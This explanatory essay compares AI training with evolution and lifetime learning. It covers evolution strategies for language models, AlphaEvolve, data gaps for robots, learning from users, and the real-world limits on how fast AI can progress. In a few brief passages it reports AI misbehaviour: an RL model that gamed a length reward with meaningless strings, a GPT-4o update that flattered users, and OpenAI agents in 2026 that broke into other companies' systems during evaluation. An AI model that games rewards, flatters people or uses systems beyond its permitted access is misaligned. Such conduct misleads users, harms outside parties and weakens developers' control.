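Developers usually average the gradient over a batch of examples and round the result. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proved that batch size and rounding affect what gradient descent can learn. If the batch is very large and the rounding coarse, gradient descent can do no more than a learner that uses statistical queries, so it can't learn parity efficiently. If the batch is small or the rounding fine enough, it can in principle reproduce any method that learns from examples, including linear algebra.

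When a computer rounds gradients between −1 and 1 to the nearest 0.001, the limit applies to batches of well over a million examples but not to batches of fewer than 125. Rounding the average over a large batch hides what any single example contributed. The proofs leave most of the range between these sizes unsettled. Abbe and colleagues designed special networks for their proof, so an ordinary network with small batches may still fail to learn parity.

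General statistical queries can measure features of the examples themselves, such as how often switch 1 is up, as well as how well a rule does. This makes no difference if the learner already knows how common each combination of conditions is, and evolution can then learn the same classes of rules as gradient descent with large batches and coarse rounding. If the learner doesn't know this, evolution is weaker. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, notes that it then can't efficiently find even a weighted vote, a rule that adds up pieces of evidence and responds if the total is high enough. A learner that uses general statistical queries can find such a rule efficiently.

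However, theorists treat two methods as equally powerful in this sense even if one takes n times as long as the other, where n is the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the slower method could take 2.7 million years to do what the faster one does in a day.

### Evolution strategies for language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that an evolutionary algorithm could work very well for the last stage of training a language model with billions of parameters. Few researchers had expected this, given the penalty described above.

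In each round, the program made 30 copies of a model and added random noise to every parameter of each copy. It scored the copies on a set of problems and compared each score with the average. It then moved the original model's parameters toward the noise that had raised scores and away from the noise that had lowered them. The program never calculated a gradient by backpropagation. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more copies on models with at most a few million parameters.

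The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows some of the models' scores, as the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Before | Best result from reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
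| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Both methods evaluated the same number of answers. Qiu and colleagues also tuned reinforcement learning's settings separately for each model, but used the same settings for every run of the evolution strategy. In most cases, the evolution strategy needed less than a fifth as many evaluations to match reinforcement learning's final score.

These results don't contradict the bowl calculation, which compares random search with an exact gradient. Reinforcement learning has to estimate its gradient from rewards. If a model writes 1,000 tokens and gets a single mark at the end, the mark doesn't show which choices helped. The evolution strategy randomly alters the parameters at the start, and each copy then answers without any further randomness. An earlier analysis that Qiu and colleagues cite found that the work needed to learn by varying actions can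 grow with the fourth power of a task's length, so a task ten times as long could take 10,000 times as much work.

The small population also suggests that only a few combinations of parameters mattered. In another experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 rounds, with 30 copies a round. That is one trial for about every 230,000 parameters, far too few if the full penalty applied. Qiu and colleagues thought this might have worked because fine-tuning needs changes in relatively few directions, as earlier research had found, but they didn't test this.

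In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar and colleagues reduced the memory and computation needed for each random change, which allowed populations of hundreds of thousands. They also used this method to train a small language model from scratch. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reported that evolution strategies came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning, but made models forget more of what they had already learned.

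Qiu and colleagues started with models that had already learned language through gradient descent. Their experiment is good evidence that random variation can improve a capable model, but it provides little evidence about whether it could have produced one.

### Informed mutations

Most random changes to a computer program stop it from running. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a language model propose the changes instead. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it automatically. The language model reads some of the best versions so far and their scores, then suggests an edit. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, stores it with its score and repeats the process.

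AlphaEvolve uses a language model to suggest edits to programs. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of the model's suggestions improves a program, but only one in a million random edits does. AlphaEvolve would then need 10,000 times fewer trials than random editing. It has found improvements that experts had missed, including a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needed 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time.

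Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing. One program it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another sped up a key calculation in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

DeepMind's researchers got worse results when they turned off the evolutionary loop, and also when they used only a smaller language model. Selection therefore contributed something the language model alone did not. But the method needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly, so it would be no faster than other methods at finding out whether a drug helps patients.

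### Inheriting what a parent learned

An animal's offspring inherit none of its memories, and social animals can pass on only what others learn from them. A trained model's parameters are a computer file, so anyone who has the file can copy it in minutes, along with everything the model has learned, and continue training from there.

A model's file can also hold far more than a genome. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, about 19 times as much as the human genome. Many copies of a model can also learn at once and combine what they learn, which wolves can't do. Each computer in a training run calculates corrections from different examples, and the program averages them, so every copy benefits from all the examples.

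Developers can also reward reasoning directly, whereas evolution rewards it only through its effect on the number of offspring. But developers have to choose the score carefully. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers of the right length, reinforcement learning sometimes taught it to write short strings of meaningless symbols. Natural selection doesn't have this problem, because evolutionary success means leaving many descendants.

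The largest shortcut is probably human culture, which a model gets from people's writing.

### Is pretraining a "crappy evolution"?

Karpathy compared pretraining to evolution in Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He pointed out that a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in much of that skill. A language model needs another way to get a good starting point. Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning the version that is practical with current technology. He described language models as "ghosts" rather than animals because they are produced by imitating documents instead of surviving.

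Patel objected that pretraining supplies knowledge, whereas evolution mostly gives animals a way of learning, because the genome can't store the strength of every connection in a brain. Karpathy replied that a model picks up facts during pretraining but also develops the ability to learn from what is in its context window. He thought the facts might even get in the way, since models rely on them too much. He would like to remove some of that knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

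People could write the text used in pretraining only because evolution had given them brains. So if pretraining stands in for evolution by copying people, critics can say that AI has only borrowed evolution's work. But that doesn't mean a machine must repeat evolution, any more than a student must repeat Newton's research to use calculus. The text also contains what human brains have produced but no plan for building one, so engineers still had to find a network design and a training method that could make use of it.

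AlphaZero relied much less on human knowledge, since it learned without any human games. People with evolved brains still wrote its learning algorithm, but that will be true of every machine people build, so we can't use that fact to estimate how long the next one will take.

The objection matters more when there is nothing suitable to borrow, as with the sense of touch or a discovery that nobody has made yet. A machine then has to search on its own, and how long that takes depends on how quickly it can test its ideas and how much it learns from each test.

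### Is training more like evolution or a lifetime?

Researchers also disagree about which of nature's two loops corresponds to training a model. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that people would probably write the learning algorithm of an AGI themselves. He compared their code to the genome and training to a lifetime. An automatic search for the learning algorithm would be much slower, because it would have to train each candidate for a long time before evaluating it.

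| In machine learning | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The code that people write | No close equivalent | The genome |
| A training run | Selection over many generations | Learning from birth to adulthood |
| The trained parameters | The genome | The connections in an adult brain |
| Learning within the context window | Learning during a life | Short-term memory |

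Pope also prefers the comparison with a lifetime of learning. He argued that human abilities grew suddenly because culture let people pass on what they learned, which evolution had mostly prevented until then. Developers can already transfer what one model learns to the next, so he saw no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

Critics reply that a jump could have other causes. For example, abilities might grow suddenly if developers enabled models to keep and build on what they learn in use. Byrnes argued in a 2025 review of the debate that today's language models depend largely on discoveries people have already made, and that a system able to make and accumulate its own discoveries would be a much bigger change.

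Pretraining partly resembles evolution. It is slow and retains little from each example, while learning in context is quick and detailed, rather like an individual's learning. Patel calculated that Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of pretraining, but 320 kilobytes in its working memory for each token in its context. That is 35 million times as much, though much of it may be redundant.

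Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ greatly depending on whether they compare AI training to a human lifetime or to evolution, because today's training runs already use more computation than a human lifetime but only a tiny fraction of what evolution used. Neither comparison can settle how long AGI will take, because gradient descent on text works differently from both. Developers can measure how fast gradient descent improves a model directly, without an analogy.

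### Could anyone make an artificial evolution work?

Some sceptics expect that, even with enough computing power, the creatures in a large simulated evolution would progress little beyond the abilities their programmers gave them. Earlier experiments support this worry. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, small programs copied themselves and competed for computer time. Some soon evolved into parasites that used other programs' code to reproduce, and hosts evolved resistance. But Tierra never produced anything like the continuing growth in complexity seen in nature.

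A richer world might help, but it would take more computation. Shortcuts could also remove something important. For example, Shulman and Bostrom counted the evolutionary race with parasites among the things engineers could leave out, but some biologists think this race is why sex persists, and sex can greatly speed up selection.

The sceptics' objection weakens estimates that treat the computation evolution used as an upper limit on what AGI needs, because those estimates assume that people would know how to set up an evolutionary search. The objection doesn't show that AI needs such a search, since today's most capable models were trained with gradient descent.

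Selection can work quickly when it starts with something that already functions. Farmers bred faster horses and woollier sheep without understanding genetics, because they began with healthy animals whose offspring varied in useful ways. Qiu et al. and DeepMind had the same advantage because they started with trained language models. A simulation that started with random programs would have to produce its first competent creatures before selection could improve them.

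## How long would learning from the real world take?

Suppose that a machine does need some experience of the real world, however efficiently it learns. If a company runs 1,000 robots for 20 hours a day, in one year they gather

1,000 × 20 × 365 = 7.3 million hours.

A year has 8,766 hours, so this is about 830 years of experience for one robot. The company can use all of it to train a single model.

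But a bigger fleet doesn't shorten steps that have to follow one another. If those steps take S years, and the machine also needs W hours of practice from N robots that each work 7,300 hours a year, then

calendar time = S + W / (7,300 × N) years.

For example, a skill that needs 7.3 million hours of practice and two years of unavoidable waiting would take three years to learn with 1,000 robots, 2.1 years with 10,000, and slightly more than two years with a million.

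### Goldberg's data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks that robots are short of data by a factor of about 100,000. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that developers use to train large models. The figure is plausible, since Qwen2.5 was trained on roughly 13.5 trillion words, which would take about 107,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break.

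Robots need a different kind of data, which pairs video with the commands sent to the motors. The largest collection Goldberg knew of held about a year of data, which people had gathered in under a year by operating many robots. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be available in 100,000 years.

He was describing a gap in data, not forecasting a wait of that length. The abstract of a talk he gave that November, published by MIT (2025), puts the gap more clearly as "100,000x". How long it takes to fill depends on how many robots are collecting data. A hundred thousand years of data is 877 million hours, which 1,000 robots would gather in 120 years and 100,000 robots in a little over 14 months.

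The hours also have to be varied. Thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but most of them weld or paint in the same way all day. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* says that the few robots now controlled by AI also tend to repeat one task under nearly the same conditions.

Goldberg proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to do a narrow job for paying customers. The robots then collect data while they work, which helps engineers improve them and extend them to similar jobs. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages, equivalent to five or six robots running nonstop. The method works, but it is still far from collecting enough data.

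### Recording people instead of robots

Other companies deny there is a shortage. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 announcement from the start-up Generalist, claimed that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding more than 10,000 a week. By April 2026 it claimed to have half a million hours. If it kept adding 10,000 hours a week, it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's 877 million. If the weekly amount doubled every year, it would need about 11 years.

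But most of these hours don't come from robots. Generalist trains its basic model on recordings of people wearing cheap sensing devices, with no robot data. Xiaomi (2026) reports using 100,000 hours from hand-held devices and more than 7,200 hours from real robots in people's homes. In November 2026 Nvidia released 100,000 hours of first-person video with head and hand tracking, out of a million hours it had collected.

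| Collection | Hours | In years | Who or what was moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's home recordings | 7,200 | 0.8 | Robots |
| Ambi's sorting machines | about 190,000 | 22 | Robots |
| Generalist's training set | 500,000 | 57 | People |
| Nvidia's full collection | 1,000,000 | 114 | People |
| 1,000 robots for a year (calculated) | 7,300,000 | 830 | Robots |
| Goldberg's target | 877,000,000 | 100,000 | Not specified |

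The companies counted these hours themselves, and they don't all count the same thing. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), cites an estimate that the world has only about 500,000 hours of high-quality data for training robots, which is as many hours as Generalist alone claims.

O'Shei (2026) says in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that collecting that much data by remote-controlling robots would take decades. That would be true of a small fleet, but 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day could record a million hours in 50 days. Staffing is the greater difficulty, because the robots would need about 2,500 operators working eight-hour shifts. Recording people is cheaper, but O'Shei notes that the video doesn't capture the forces involved and that engineers have to translate the movements to a robot's body.

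But robots may need far fewer than 877 million hours. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than a seven-thousandth of Goldberg's target, and can cook, drive and fold laundry. A robot might not learn as quickly, since people start with evolved brains and a sense of touch. Still, the comparison shows that the amount of text a language model needs is a poor measure of how much experience manual skills require.

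Generalist says its GEN-1 model needs only about an hour of robot data to learn a new task. In the company's own tests, GEN-1 reached an average success rate of 99 per cent on a few tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones. The previous model averaged 64 per cent, and models trained without human recordings averaged 19 per cent. The company admits that GEN-1 does less well on other tasks.

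It also reports that errors in predicting the next action fall as a power of the amount of data:

error = (c / D)^α,

where D is the amount of data, and c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the error, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase. Under such a law, a robot with a thousandth of Goldberg's data would make about eight times the error. That might be good enough for packing phones but not for surgery.

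### Robots that practise on the job

Robots can also learn from their own attempts, and they can learn some simple skills quickly. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues put a four-legged robot on its back and let it learn without a simulator or demonstrations. It rolled over within 5 minutes, could stand about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. When the researchers began pushing it with a pole, it learned within 10 minutes to keep its balance or get up again quickly.

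This robot used an earlier version of Dreamer 4's method, but it learned its world model from its own movements instead of recordings of people. A robot arm took longer, about eight hours, to learn to move balls between two bins using camera images.

By 2025 companies were using practice to improve models that already had considerable skill. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The model then attempted a task many times, and people marked each attempt as a success or failure. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. If an action reduced the predicted number of steps by more than a set amount, the training program labelled it as good. The model learned from both good and bad actions with their labels attached, so engineers could then request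 good actions.

Each round of practice at folding T-shirts and shorts used 300 attempts on four robots. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so a round took at most 17 hours of robot time. After two rounds, the robots folded 50 per cent more items an hour. Assembling cardboard boxes took 960 attempts a round, and a person could step in to correct the robot in 360 of them. The number of boxes assembled an hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. The company reports that practice more than doubled output and roughly halved failures on the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry.

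In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with the robot maker AGIBOT to train one model on a larger fleet of 16 two-armed robots. The robots did eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The model reached an average success rate of 95 per cent, typically after a few hours of real-world practice.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that pooled their attempts. When one failed, the training program took roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searched the whole fleet's successful runs for similar moments. The model then trained more on what the successful robots had done at those moments. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. The researchers tested the trained model on two robots that had not contributed any training data. When each robot practised for the same time, larger fleets generally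 did better, so parallel practice saves calendar time for these tasks.

People still had to teach the robots the basics first, then judge every attempt and put the objects back. These projects therefore show how quickly practice can improve a trained robot at a particular job, but they give little indication of how long a robot would take to learn housework in general.

A fleet also can't do all its practice at once. *Physical AI* describes a cycle of collecting a batch of attempts, updating the model and checking it on a real robot. Each round has to wait for the last, but the rounds here took hours or days. A world model can save some attempts by rejecting actions that look likely to fail, but according to the same survey, it can't replace measuring what actually happens.

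### A billion users

A program with no body can learn from the real world on a much larger scale. AI assistants have more than a billion weekly users, and every conversation is an interaction with a real person. In July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, OpenAI counted roughly 18 billion messages a week. If each message took a minute of interaction, that would be 300 million hours a week, or 100,000 years of interaction in about three weeks.

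Only some of users' conversations with AI become training data. OpenAI's policy allows it to train on personal users' conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business customers' data by default. In 2025, Anthropic began asking personal users to choose whether it may train on theirs. Neither company publishes what share of conversations it uses or how much they improve its models.

The company behind the programming tool Cursor reported in September 2025 that its code-completion model handled over 400 million requests a day. Users accept or reject each suggestion, and the company used these decisions as rewards to train the model. It needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. By the company's account, the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

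Learning from users went less well for OpenAI. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that the ratings had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. A billion people can give a lot of feedback about what they like, but much less about whether the advice they got was right.

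Agents that work on live software get firmer evidence. If an agent repairs a company's website, the tests pass or fail within minutes, and a programmer may accept the change the same day. But the most useful feedback is sometimes the slowest. It might take a year for anyone to discover a security hole in the new code.

### Waits that more copies don't shorten

A large clinical trial can be faster than a small one. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to continue until 100 patients have had heart attacks, and 1 per cent of patients have one each year. The trial would take five years with 2,000 patients and one year with 10,000. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid-19 vaccine on about 43,000 people in 2020, while the disease was spreading quickly, and had their main result in under four months.

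But if the heart drug damages the liver only after three years of use, a one-year trial won't detect the damage, however many patients it includes. The trial has to last at least as long as the effect takes to appear.

Living things also grow at their own pace. Since 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues have been breeding 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, at six or seven generations a day. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. When the researchers restarted the experiment from frozen samples, bacteria from later generations were more likely to acquire the ability. An earlier mutation had apparently made this more likely. With 1,000 populations, one might have acquired the ability sooner by luck, but a later mutation still wouldn't have been useful until the earlier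 one had happened.

Social experiments can take the longest. If a government wants to know how a new kind of nursery school affects adult earnings, it has to wait about 20 years for the children to grow up, no matter how many schools take part. An AI could study the records of past reforms in an afternoon, but those records may not include the reform the government wants to test.

### Is experience incompressible?

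The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that some learning can't be hurried. His novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) follows people who spend years raising digital creatures. One of them concludes that it takes 20 years to produce the common sense that comes from 20 years in the world, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible". Chiang made a similar claim himself in a talk for a Santa Fe Institute working group, and added that some things can be learned only by dealing with intelligent beings.

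A list of a million coin tosses is incompressible in the technical sense, but a computer can read it in a fraction of a second. Much experience is also repetitive. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages, and they surely learned nothing new from most of them.

Even if the first system needed 20 years, the second wouldn't, because developers can copy the first. Chiang's argument would then apply only to the first system, whereas it applies to every child.

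His claim is more convincing for experience that depends on other people. Nobody can find out how a friendship changes over ten years by having 1,000 friendships that last a few days each. A model can quickly read letters, diaries and novels about long friendships, but none of them describes what happens between a particular person and a new kind of machine. Whether a machine has to know this to count as intelligent is a separate question.

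### Two accounts of the speed limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is in short supply. Besides the pace of the outside world, he lists four other limits:

- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but can't test them without results from bigger accelerators.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormously capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
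- Laws, habits and public opposition hold some things back.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

In biology, he estimates that a powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. That tenfold acceleration would be a huge change, but it is much less than one would expect from the speed of computers alone.

Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and sample-size calculations support this. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers need about 385 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. If it raises the rate to 90 per cent, they need only about 17 in each group. Better drugs would therefore need smaller trials, although researchers would still have to watch for late side effects.

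Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on people and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they note that factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

One of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in development, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the infection.

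AI can spread quickly because it doesn't need new factories. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people in under three years, on phones and computers they already owned. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having a tool is not the same as relying on it. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since then, but the distinction still matters, because a hospital that can buy a program in a day may still need years to find out which decisions to trust it with.

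### When live tests are dangerous

Safety limits how much practice developers can give an AI in the real world, even when feedback would come quickly. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

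A thousand cars could do it in 15 months. But if they all run the same software, a dangerous fault in it would be in all 1,000 cars at once. Careful companies therefore begin with a few cars and add more as the results come in, so some of the testing happens in sequence rather than in parallel. After a major change to the software, they may also have to collect much of the evidence again.

AI agents on computers raise the same problem. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. In September it said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, because agents had again reached systems they weren't supposed to use. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

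OpenAI paused these agents because it could not reliably keep their actions within bounds. The slowness of the physical world was not the reason, since the agents could act in seconds. Better containment would shorten such pauses, and a developer that cared less about the risk might not pause at all.

### Delays to building and delays to use

In his essay, Amodei assumes that a very powerful AI already exists and considers what it could achieve. Most of the limits he describes therefore delay the benefits of AI, not its development. For example, an AI that designs a cancer drug has to wait years for the trial results, but it could design the drug before the trial began. The trial delays AI development only if developers need the results to train the next system.

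The 40 years of factory redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also concern use. Their sepsis example is different, because Epic's tool didn't work properly and the fault showed up only in hospitals. Using a tool like this is part of developing it, so anything that slows its use also slows its development.

The shortage of robot data makes it slower to build capable robots. It needn't delay a system that writes software or proves theorems, which can get feedback from tests and proof checkers. AI research also involves waiting, because a new training method may need a run of several weeks before anyone knows how well it works. But faster chips, or more of them, can shorten many of those waits.

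OpenAI's September pause covered both training and use. If Sutton's big world hypothesis is right, even a machine that learned without interruption could never finish. People don't finish learning either, and a surgeon starts operating long before she has seen every complication.
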